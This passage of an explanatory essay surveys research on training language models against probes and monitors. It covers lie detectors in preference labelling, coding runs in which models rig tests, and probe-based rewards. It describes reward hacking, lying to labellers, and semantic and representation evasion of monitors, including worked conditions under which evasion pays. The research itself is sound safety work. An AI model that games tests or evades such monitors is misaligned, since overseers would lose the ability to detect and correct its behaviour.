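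*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models with a loss of the first kind. For each token with raw score s, the loss is max(0, 1 + s), which is zero when s falls to −1 or below. A KL penalty on ordinary instructions protects the model's other abilities. When the probe was frozen, the activations quickly crossed its boundary but the unwanted behaviour continued. Updating the probe during training changed this result.

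### Evasion without a gradient through the probe

Reinforcement learning can still teach a model to exploit a scorer when no gradient passes through the scorer. For example, a coding model can learn to rig the tests that score its code. The model only has to produce a successful trick occasionally. If one in 10,000 of a model's answers is a cheat that the probe misses, a run that samples 150,000 answers will contain about 15 of them, and training will make each one more likely.

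This objection is correct about semantic evasion, in which the model changes what it writes. Representation evasion is different, because a network can change its activations without changing its output. Suppose someone multiplies every matrix that writes to the activations by a rotation A, and every matrix that reads from them by the inverse of A. The activations change from h to Ah, but the later layers undo the rotation, so the model gives every answer the same probability. In the two-number model, a quarter turn moves the test-rigging answer from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), and the monitor's score for it falls from 2 to −5.

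A gradual rotation of this kind leaves log π unchanged, so the policy gradient has no component in that direction. Unlike the loss gradient, it therefore doesn't push the model to rotate its activations, however much this would lower the score.

Despite the rotation argument, activations may still move under reinforcement learning, because most changes to the weights affect output and activations together. Training makes a low-scoring answer more likely by strengthening the computations that led to it, and this may also lower the scores of other texts. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to produce representation evasion. It is still unclear how much protection the missing gradient gives, and the essay lists this among its open questions. A commenter on the essay expects reinforcement learning to do more damage than training through a probe's gradient, reasoning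 that evasion learned through one probe's gradient would fool only that probe.

A developer can eliminate the activation term by computing the score from a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the trained model's answer, so changes in the trained model's activations can't affect the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* when they trained Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to correct or retract its false claims. The reward included probes' estimates of whether each correction or retraction was good, and two ratings of the text's quality.

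After 360 training steps, the model made 10% fewer false claims even without the corrections. In a test on one seed, the reward probes picked out good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that honest correction was easier to learn than evasion in this case, and warn that further training could change this. Scoring with probes cost roughly $3,800 over the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large language model with web search.

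A frozen copy of the original model doesn't prevent semantic evasion. If its activations don't reveal a certain kind of false claim, training can still favour claims of that kind.

### Preference labels from a probe

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model even less information about the probe. For a pair with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the gradient of its loss is

−β · σ(−Δ) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻) ]

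where β is the strength of the KL penalty and Δ measures how far training has already shifted the model towards y⁺. Neither the probe's weights nor its score appears. The probe contributes one bit per pair, by deciding which answer is y⁺.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested both this method and a loss term. They prompted a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training to reply to toxic online comments. Each linear probe read the activations at one layer, averaged over a reply. They trained each probe on 500 replies that a text classifier had labeled for toxicity.

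For DPO, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply with the lowest probe score was labeled preferred, and the one with the highest was labeled rejected. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also made pairs using the text classifier's scores. They then measured toxicity on 100 new comments and tested the probes used to make the labels, probes held out of training, and fresh probes trained on the finished model.

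| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier's labels | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe's labels | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes' labels | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
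| Supervised, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before DPO, 23% of replies were toxic. Labels from the text classifier reduced toxicity the most but made it harder for probes to detect, even though no probe had influenced the training. Labels from probes reduced toxicity slightly less, but probes detected it better than they did after training with the classifier's labels.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features that separate preferred from rejected answers. The DPO gradient gives only limited support to this idea, because it contains no term for the probe's features. A simpler explanation for why the probes kept working is that they scored the replies before training began, so later changes to the activations couldn't alter any label. But this doesn't explain why training on the classifier's labels did more damage.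 The few toxic replies left after that training may have been borderline cases, which are hard for any probe.

The differences could also be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and describe the results as noisy. The gap between 11% and 15% is four replies out of 100. Even the fall from 23% to 14% is about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of replies are independent.

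In the supervised experiments, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments and added λ times the frozen probe's output to the usual loss, with gradients passing through the probe. Adding this term might let a developer train on unfiltered text without making the model more toxic. Ordinary training raised toxicity from 22% to 38%, while with the probe term it rose to 35%, a difference of three replies. In a separate test of ways to combine ten probes, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 didn't reliably reduce toxicity further.

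This weak effect makes sense because the comments were fixed. The model could lower its penalty only by computing different activations for the same toxic text, not by writing something else. A model can do that by shifting all its activations against w, which lowers every score but keeps their order. In the two-number model, subtracting 0.6w from both answers lowers the test-rigging score from 2 to −1 and the honest score from −1 to −4. The AUC is still perfect, but a threshold of 0 no longer flags the test-rigging answer.

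Wehner and Fritz believe something similar happened in their experiments, because the probes' AUC fell only slightly. If so, a new threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy. A developer who uses a loss term should therefore check the true positive rate at the threshold in use, as well as the AUC.

### Lie detectors in the labelling step

Toxicity is easy to see in text, so Wehner and Fritz's setting gives little reason to use a probe. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case where a probe would be more useful. In their setup, a developer has cheap labellers, who prefer a pleasing lie if they don't notice it, and expensive labellers, who can recognise lies. The developer runs a lie detector on every answer and sends suspicious ones to the expensive labellers.

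Using a detector to choose which answers to review saves money when lies are rare. In one of Cundy and Gleave's calculations, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on 300 lies catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. Finding the 300 lies takes about 3,000 expensive labels, and reviewing the flagged answers takes another 15,000. If the developer spent the same 18,000 labels on random checks, most lies would go unnoticed, and lying would get more reward on average than telling the truth. With the detector, lying would get much less reward, provided the model didn't adapt.

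To test whether models adapt, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples written by large language models. Each has background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie that the background contradicts. In one example, a fault has caused an app to show unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the lie denies any incident.

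Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train the detector, 5% for the final evaluation and the remaining 90% to train the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The detector was a linear probe on the model's middle layer at the last token of the answer, and it had an AUC of 0.993. They could choose its true positive rate by moving its threshold.

The rest of the procedure had four steps:

1. Give each truthful answer a reward of 1, each undetected lie 2 and each detected lie −1.
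2. Turn the rewards into simulated choices, so that the answer with the higher reward usually wins. An undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the stated formula gives 12%, although the paper says 5%.
3. Train the model briefly on the winning answers. The result is the reference model for the KL penalty.
4. Train it further on the choices, using either DPO or reinforcement learning.

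The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. A reward model trained on the simulated choices scored the answers. GPT-4o judged whether the finished model's answers to new questions were lies, and agreed with human judgements 91% of the time. Each setting had at least two seeds.

The detector ran only during labelling, and only on the original model's activations. The model in training could therefore evade it only by writing different lies, since changing its own activations had no effect on the detector.

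| Model | True positive rate of the detector | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | none used | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies rose above 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 70 to 75%. The detector used in labelling missed nearly all of these lies. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

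Both methods used the same labels, so the likely reason for the gap is that GRPO trains on answers the model samples itself. Cundy and Gleave sampled eight answers per prompt. Suppose seven are truthful and get a reward of 1, while the eighth is an undetected lie and gets 2. The lie's reward is then about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, so training strongly reinforces it. DPO only compares the two answers the dataset gives for each prompt, which other models wrote. At a true positive rate of 82%, the lie is labelled as the better answer in roughly a fifth of pairs. The DPO model lied at a similar rate, so it seems to have learned how often lies were preferred without learning to choose lies that would escape detection.

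### Why a 70% detection rate did not deter lying

If the detector caught every lie with the same probability p, whatever the lie said, the average reward for lying would be

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, while lying earns 2 − 3p on average, where p is the monitor's true positive rate. Lying therefore earns a higher average reward only if p < ⅓. At a true positive rate of 70%, a lie would earn −0.1 on average, yet GRPO produced models that mostly lied.

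The calculation fails because the detector consistently misses some kinds of lie, and its true positive rate of 70% applies to the lies in the dataset, not to those the model learns to tell. Suppose a certain wording appears in 30% of the lies the detector misses and in 5% of those it catches. Out of 1,000 lies, the detector misses 300, of which 90 have this wording, and catches 700, of which 35 have it. The detector therefore misses 72% of lies with this wording. These lies earn 1.16 on average, so a model that switches to this wording does better by lying than by telling the truth.

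More generally, the model benefits on average from a kind of lie when the detector misses more than two-thirds of lies of that kind. If the detector catches a fraction p of all lies, this happens when that kind is more than 2p/(1 − p) times as common among missed lies as among caught ones.

| True positive rate on the dataset | Average reward for a lie from the dataset | How many times as common a kind of lie must be among missed lies for it to pay |
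|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 18 |
| 95% | −0.85 | 38 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 198 |

A better detector therefore helps more than the average suggests. On balance, training rewards the wording in the example, which is six times as common among missed lies, at a true positive rate of 70% but not at 90%. A better detector also leaves the model fewer missed lies to learn from. Of 58,500 training examples, about 17,500 would be missed lies at 70% and 5,850 at 90%.

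The effect on training depends on how well the reward model learns the detector's mistakes. If it can't distinguish the lies the detector misses from the ones it catches, it gives all lies about the same reward, and the simple break-even roughly applies. If it can, it gives the missed lies high rewards, and GRPO trains the policy to produce them. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second type of reward model directly on the rewards instead of the choices, which makes the detector's mistakes easier to learn. This generally led to more lying at the same true positive rate.

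This second reward model recognised about 55% of missed lies at a true positive rate of 70%, and 35% at 88%. Over the same range, the share of lies in the trained model's answers fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the modest change in recognition alone explains so large a fall. The rising threshold may explain some of the rest, since a profitable lie must be 4.7 times as common among missed lies at 70%, but 14.7 times as common at 88%.

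Wong and colleagues' results with simulated monitors that erred at random point the same way. Cheating rose and fell with its expected reward, and these monitors did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

In the GRPO run with a true positive rate of 57%, almost all the answers scored below the threshold used in labelling, but many of the lies that got past the detector still scored well above truthful answers. This is expected with a yes-or-no label, because it gives no extra reward for scores far below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have produced more false positives.

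### The KL penalty as a brake

The KL penalty can keep a model honest if its reference model is honest. Among all possible models, the one that maximises average reward minus β times the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

μ(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

where μ(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer and r(y) is its reward. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so full training would multiply the odds of that lie against the truth by exp(1/β). That is a factor of about 2.7 for β = 1 and 150 for β = 0.2. For Cundy and Gleave's default, β = 0.1, it is about 22,000. A lie that the reference model tells once for every 10,000 truthful answers would then become more common than the truth.

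Real training stops before this point, and reward models make mistakes, so these figures show only how sensitive the outcome is to β. The experiments showed the same tendency. With a true positive rate of about 70%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. With a true positive rate of about 90%, β mattered much less. The answers also became less natural as β fell, and at 0.001 they all followed one template. Changing β made no significant difference for DPO.

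Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models can rely on the KL penalty, because training for reasoning uses smaller and smaller values of its coefficient, β. A strong penalty also limits what the model can learn about its task.

### What the experiment leaves out

Cundy and Gleave used a formula in place of human labellers. Their simulated cheap labellers consistently tended to prefer an undetected lie, while real people sometimes notice lies or dislike them for other reasons. The rewards also didn't depend on the quality of an answer. In practice, a model can get a higher reward by being more helpful, so it has something to improve besides its lies.

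Other simplifications probably made the detector look better than it would in practice. It was trained on lies from the same dataset as the ones it had to catch, and half of the answers were lies, so examples were plentiful. The starting model had also already been trained to be honest. A developer who wants to catch a rare kind of deception may have to train the detector on artificial examples and then use it on the model's own lies.

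The results also don't show what would happen in a much larger model. There was no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Detectors improved with model size, from an AUC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a detector's mistakes.

In one version of the method, the developer skips the expensive review and treats every flagged answer as a lie. With 60,000 lies and as many truthful answers, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 reviews. Early results were similar to those of the full method at true positive rates of 80 to 90%. Above that, lying seemed to increase again, mainly because of one run at 95%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that false positives caused this, because a truthful answer that gets a bad reward reveals something about what the detector reacts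 to.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering gives training the least information about the probe, because the model is never trained on the flagged texts. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used filtering to address a fault in the open model OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

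The researchers averaged the change in activations between refusing and complying answers to get a direction for the fault. They then compared this direction with the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs. In many of the pairs that matched best, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Removing the 30,000 best-matching pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the two labels in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 using a language model and $320 using a gradient-based method.

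The same method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports no reduction even after removing 60,000 pairs, and suggests that the cause was spread thinly over the data. Filtering can work only if a limited set of examples causes the behaviour and the probe can find them.

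Filtering the dataset with a probe can also leave a biased set of bad examples. If 10% of the dataset is bad and the probe has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, filtering lowers the bad share to 2.2%, but the remaining bad examples are all ones the probe missed. If the model still learns the bad behaviour from them, it may learn a form that the same probe can't detect.

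During reinforcement learning, the bias can build up because the model keeps producing new answers. Cheats that the probe misses stay in the training data and earn full reward. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers, their probes showed no representation drift, but the cheating continued.

### Which use to choose

When the bad examples are already in a fixed dataset, a developer should start by using the probe to filter the data or assign preference labels. Both methods apply the probe before training begins, so it never scores new answers from the model during training. Repeatedly sampling new answers and labelling them with the same probe could teach the model to evade it, even with DPO.

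When a task needs reinforcement learning because the model has to discover good answers for itself, the evidence favours reading the score from a frozen copy of the original model. This prevents the trained model from gaining through representation drift, but it requires an extra pass through the frozen copy. Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90% and strong regularisation towards an honest reference model. Their detector reached a true positive rate of about 91% with 1% false positives, but raising it above 99% produced more than 10% false positives.

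The true positive rate has to hold for the lies the model currently tells. A developer can estimate it during training by having experts review a random sample of answers, including ones the detector didn't flag. If an undetected lie earns U, the truth T and a detected lie D, lying pays on average once the detection rate falls below

(U − T) / (U − D)

With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, this is one third. Lowering D from −1 to −9 would reduce it to one eleventh. At a true positive rate of 70% on the dataset, a kind of lie would have to be 23 times as common among missed lies as among detected ones, instead of 4.7 times, to raise the model's expected reward. But no penalty on detected lies can deter a lie that the detector never catches. To deter that lie, the developer has to reduce U, for example by giving labellers the information they need to recognise lies without the detector.

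The essay on using model internals argues that training tends to take the easiest path, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. The probe can therefore be easier to fool when the model can solve most of its problems honestly than when it can get its reward only by cheating.

A loss term with a frozen probe has the least support. It gives the model the most precise information about how to lower its score, and in the experiments above it either led to evasion or barely changed the behaviour. A developer who still wants to use a loss term should plan to update the probe during training. With any method, the developer should keep some probes out of the model's training and use them to check the finished model.

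## Using a probe as a penalty or reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a hard test for a probe, because the model keeps writing new answers and training reinforces whichever ones score well. In two studies, Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda penalised a model whenever a monitor flagged its answer. A probe penalty stopped the cheating in the first study, but in the second the same model learned to cheat in most runs despite the penalty. Goodfire instead used probes as the reward and reported a large drop in false claims.

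### Three runs without cheating

In the earlier study, *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained the open model Qwen3-4B on the programming problems described above. The model could pass these problems by replacing the function that ran the tests. Each prompt named that function.

Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it cheated in 79% of evaluation answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

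The researchers then repeated the training with a monitor and subtracted 3 points, the full reward for passing, from every answer it flagged. The probe was a linear classifier that was right about 80% of the time during training. The model did not learn to cheat in any of the three runs with the probe, and no run produced more than three successful cheats. For comparison, the researchers simulated a monitor by flipping a random 10% of the true labels. Although this monitor was more accurate than the probe, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the finished models cheated in 15% of answers on average.

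The failed run shows how a 10% miss rate can be enough for training to reinforce cheating. A detected cheat kept 0.5 points for code that compiled, while a missed one earned 3.5, so cheats earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average. Most honest answers failed the tests and earned 0.5. GRPO reinforces answers that score above the average for their problem, so it reinforced cheating on problems the model couldn't solve. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for cheats to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake.

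### Ten seeds and unfamiliar data

A November 2026 study by Wong and colleagues used the same model and coding loophole, and added two other environments. This time the researchers trained the probes on data unrelated to the environments, as a developer who didn't know the loophole in advance would have to.

| Environment | How the model cheats | Probe's training data | Probe's AUC on answers from the environment |
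|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | replaces the tests | deception | 0.84 |
| Medical chat | agrees with a patient's mistaken diagnosis | sycophancy | 0.65 |
| Biographies | invents facts to make the text more detailed | hallucination | 0.68 |

Each setting had ten runs with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. The coding runs lasted 400 steps. A run counted as a failure if cheats outnumbered correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level. Most coding runs with a penalty on flagged answers failed. The models trained against the probe did slightly worse than the untrained model on problems without the loophole.

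The most likely reason for the different result is the probe's training data. The 2025 probe was trained on cheats that exploited this loophole and two similar ones, written by models that had already learned to cheat. Its AUC was 0.99. The deception probe used in 2026 caught 51% of coding cheats at its normal threshold and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other answers. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on examples of the coding loophole, it suppressed cheating again.

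Three clean runs with different seeds are also weak evidence, because even if 63% of runs with the 2025 probe would end in cheating, three in a row would still be clean about 5% of the time. The longer training probably mattered less, since the model was already evading the deception probe within the first 200 steps. The later probe also had a different design, with a small neural network and attention, because simpler probes in early experiments had been easy to evade with longer answers.

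### Text changed before activations

Wong and colleagues saved the model at intervals during training and ran each saved version's answers through both that version and the original model. In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first. The model found kinds of cheating that the probe already missed on the original model's activations, and cheating became its main behaviour. Representation evasion began only after that. A developer who tested only the final model would have found both kinds of evasion but not the order in which they appeared.

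Cheating took over before the model's activations drifted, so it didn't depend on that drift. One plausible reason for the drift is that once nearly every answer cheats and passes, the answers' rewards differ mainly in the penalty. Training then favours whatever lowers the probe's score, even though the policy gradient has no term for moving the activations directly.

The drift was mostly confined to layers near the one used for the penalty. The penalty used a probe at layer 22 of 36, and scores there fell sharply. Probe scores drifted somewhat at layer 18 and slightly upwards at layers 27 and 35, but did not drift at layer 9. Reading several layers could therefore help against representation evasion. It would help less against semantic evasion, because new text changes the activations at every layer.

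Semantic evasion can also carry over to monitors that weren't used in training. Wong and colleagues trained some models against a language model that judged the text of their answers. Text that explained or justified the code became more common in the cheating answers, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs they examined. The accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. These judges may all have been too weak or shared a flaw in their instructions, but a developer can't assume that a second monitor will catch what the first one misses.

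### Random errors and consistent errors

At both 90% and 70% accuracy, simulated monitors with random errors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, and the models trained with them solved at least as many problems. In 2025, the probe had done better than a more accurate simulated monitor, but that ranking depended on a single failed run.

A model can exploit consistent errors, like those of Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, but random errors don't favor any particular kind of cheating. Accuracy measured before training counts both kinds of error equally.

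With random errors, it is possible to work out roughly when honest work pays. Let a be the monitor's accuracy and s the share of honest attempts that pass the tests. With a penalty of 3 points, the average rewards are

cheating: 0.5 + 3(1 − a)

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

The last term is there because the monitor also flags some honest attempts. Honest work earns more when

1 − a < s/2

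So an honest attempt earns more than cheating only if the monitor's error rate is less than half the model's success rate. Wong and colleagues give an example in which the model solves about 35% of problems and the monitor is 90% accurate. Cheating then earns an average reward of 0.8, and an honest attempt earns about 1.25. If the model solved only 15% of problems, an honest attempt would earn 0.65, which is less than cheating would earn with the same monitor.

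At a 35% success rate, a monitor with 70% accuracy doesn't meet the condition, because cheating earns 1.4 and honest work 0.65. The real monitors did no better than this one, which is a poor sign for them.

The results for the judges are more evidence that accuracy before training is a poor guide to accuracy during training. The four language models used as judges performed similarly on a fixed set of answers, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy when models were trained against them. Models trained against GLM 5.1, one of the stronger judges, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before giving a score helped Qwen3 but made GLM worse.

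### Probes trained on the model's own cheats

If a probe's training data explain much of its failure, a developer could let the model cheat first and train the probe on the results. Wong and colleagues tried this in the coding environment. They collected cheating and honest answers from the finished models of the first three unmonitored runs and trained a probe on those answers, which reached an AUC of 0.983. They then restarted training with this probe as a penalty, using the same three seeds and seven new ones.

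| Probe's training data | Seeds | Average drift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception datasets | all ten | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| The model's own cheats | the three that supplied the data | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| The model's own cheats | seven new ones | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

The new probe suppressed cheating with both the old and new seeds. With the old seeds, the model didn't learn to cheat in any run and its activations didn't drift. With the new seeds, the activations drifted at least as much as they did with the deception probe. Changing the order of the training problems was apparently enough to make the probe easier to evade.

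Doing a full training run to collect cheats and then repeating it with the same seed would be too expensive for most large models. The paper's appendix also indicates that these runs used easier problems, some of which had appeared in the probe's training data. Both would make the probe look more effective than it would be in practice.

Drift can make a probe miss more cheats even when the model doesn't cheat during training. In one run, the deception probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of the answers, all of them false alarms. The model could get more reward by lowering the probe's scores on its honest answers. Over 400 steps, the average drift reached −0.2 and the flags almost disappeared. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on a saved collection of cheats. It caught 48% of them, down from 89% before the run.

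This model hadn't cheated, and the probe had stopped flagging honest answers, so a developer would have seen nothing to worry about. But if the model had started to cheat later, the probe would have missed about half the cases. A penalty can therefore weaken a probe even when there is no bad behaviour to punish, and the risk is greater when the probe often flags honest answers.

### How strong the penalty should be

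A weak penalty leaves cheating profitable, while a strong one makes the probe's score the main thing the model can improve. Wong and colleagues measured this balance by dividing the average size of the penalty by the average size of the other rewards during the first 20 steps. They changed the balance in three ways:

- the penalty's weight, at half, equal to or double the reward for a correct answer
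- the probe's threshold
- the form of the intervention, which could be a fixed penalty on flagged answers, a penalty proportional to the score, or dropping flagged answers from training

Runs in which the monitor made up more of the reward were less likely to end in cheating or collapse (r = −0.65). They also tended to have more negative drift, though this correlation was weak (r = −0.24). With low weights or high thresholds, the model learned to cheat without first having to evade the probe. At the strictest threshold, for example, the deception probe caught only 13% of cheats. At the loosest, it caught 88% but also flagged about 40% of other answers.

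The strongest setting, with double weight and a penalty proportional to the probe score, caused a different failure. In 40% of runs, training collapsed and the model gave only incorrect answers. By then, nearly every answer was losing points. A useless answer with a low probe score earned more than a serious attempt that failed the tests and had a higher probe score, so training reinforced useless answers. Among runs trained against probes, those that collapsed had an average drift of −0.62, about twice as large as in the new-seed runs above. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed, two of them from another cause.

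Dropping flagged answers avoids drift, but it doesn't teach the model that cheating is bad. Even with a perfect monitor, the model still ended up cheating in four of ten runs. The monitor flagged only successful cheats, so failed attempts to replace the tests and correct solutions that replaced them unnecessarily stayed in the training data. The model therefore replaced the tests more and more often.

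In the 2025 study, discarding too many answers also caused problems. One run with a probe discarded more than half of its answers, leaving so few that missed cheats made up most of what the model learned from. A penalty was less sensitive to the monitor's errors. A language-model judge whose overall accuracy fell to about 50% during training still gave some protection when used as a penalty, because it flagged 85% to 95% of cheats, but its false alarms made the model learn less about programming.

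### Easier problems

Wong and colleagues could also reduce cheating without changing the monitor, by training the model on easier problems. They made three sets of 992 coding problems, of which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% on average. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set learned to cheat, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest, where cheating also began about 70 steps later. Runs with probe and judge penalties showed the same tendency.

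A possible explanation is that GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. If the model already solves a problem every time, a cheat earns the same 3.5 points as the honest answers and gains no advantage. If the model never solves it, honest answers earn 0.5 points, so a single undetected cheat scores far above the average. Easy problems therefore give a newly discovered cheat fewer chances to spread. They also allow the monitor to make more random errors. By the formula above, its error rate must stay below 10% when the model solves 20% of problems, but can reach about 24% when the model solves 49%.

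To check whether easier problems had only delayed the cheating, Wong and colleagues continued the unmonitored runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change. Giving partial credit for each test passed, which also makes honest progress easier to reward, did not significantly delay cheating.

### Applying the findings to two other environments

Wong and colleagues combined these findings in the medical and biography environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them when using probes, but kept the penalty and used a more capable model when using judges.

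| Environment and monitor | Effect of the plain penalty on cheating | Effect of the improved design on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | none | down 22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | some reduction | down 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | none | down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | none | down 86.2 points |

The reductions are relative to training without a monitor. In medical chat, both improved designs reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe version lowered performance by 1.2 points, and the judge version did not lower it.

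The medical probe's success is surprising for a classifier with an AUC of 0.65. Its new threshold raised the share of cheats it caught from 18% to 75%, but also raised the share of good answers it flagged from 10% to 48%. Training discarded a large share of the good answers, yet the model still learned almost as much from the rest. Discarding good answers may be acceptable when a model can easily write more. Wong and colleagues set this threshold using answers from the environment, which a developer who knew nothing about the loophole couldn't do.

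The biography probe did badly because the cheats changed. It caught 68% of the invented biographies in an earlier test, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat. The improved judge prevented nearly all the cheating, but only 32% of the model's claims were supported, compared with 49% after training without the loophole.

All these results come from one small model that answered without writing out its reasoning, in environments where the researchers knew the loophole and could count how often the model cheated. A larger model might evade the probe in more complicated ways, and its developer might not know which behaviors to count as cheating.

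### Probes as the reward

The previous section described how Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B for correcting its own false claims. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

The method works in four steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. For each suspect claim, the model chooses in a separate context whether to keep it, correct it or retract it, and writes a response.
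3. A third probe grades corrections and a fourth grades retractions. Both read a frozen copy of the original model.
4. The reward is the probe's grade multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance, so a response has to do well on all three.

With the whole system running and the probes choosing the best of 32 responses, the model's answers contained 58% fewer false claims than the original model's. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts. The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it made later claims more accurate, which accounts for another 35. The remaining 13 came from the corrected and retracted claims themselves.

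Much of this reduction didn't need reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues report on Goodfire's website that inserting the untrained model's own corrections gave a 24.9% reduction through their effect on later claims. With both monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model's total reduction was roughly 31%. The 10 points are therefore the clearest measure of how training changed the model's ordinary answers.

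The model doesn't seem to have achieved this by saying less, since it made 63.4 factual claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, judged whether the claims were true, so the result doesn't depend on the probes' scores. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so the model could have learned to exploit mistakes that Gemini and the probes shared. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand for such problems.

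The grading probes still worked on the trained model's activations, and so did the monitoring probes, which were not used in the reward. About 85% of the claims the monitoring probes flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims. Without the same figures for the original model, it is hard to say whether training weakened these probes.

In the paper, Prasad and colleagues warn that further training could make evasion easier than honest correction. The website account is more confident, saying that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment didn't really compare the two, because the frozen copy left the model nothing to gain from changing its own activations. It does suggest that honest corrections were easier to learn than text that fooled the probes.

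Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the company announced a $150 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation, along with a new research programme on using interpretability to guide training. RLFR was the first result it published from that programme.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write useful practice tasks for other models, and grades each task with a probe on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The paper also tries groups of probes, to reduce overfitting to one probe and to stop the tasks from narrowing to a few topics. Using a frozen copy can't prevent either problem, because both involve changes in the text the trained model writes.

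### An accurate probe that failed as a reward

A Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), found the opposite of Goodfire's result. The students trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles that required combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy by 12 points.

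They then used the probe's score as the only reward. For about 30 steps, the score and the true accuracy stayed close together. After 100 steps, the average score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy had fallen 25 points, from 57% to 32%. When only the model's first answer was counted, accuracy fell 31 points.

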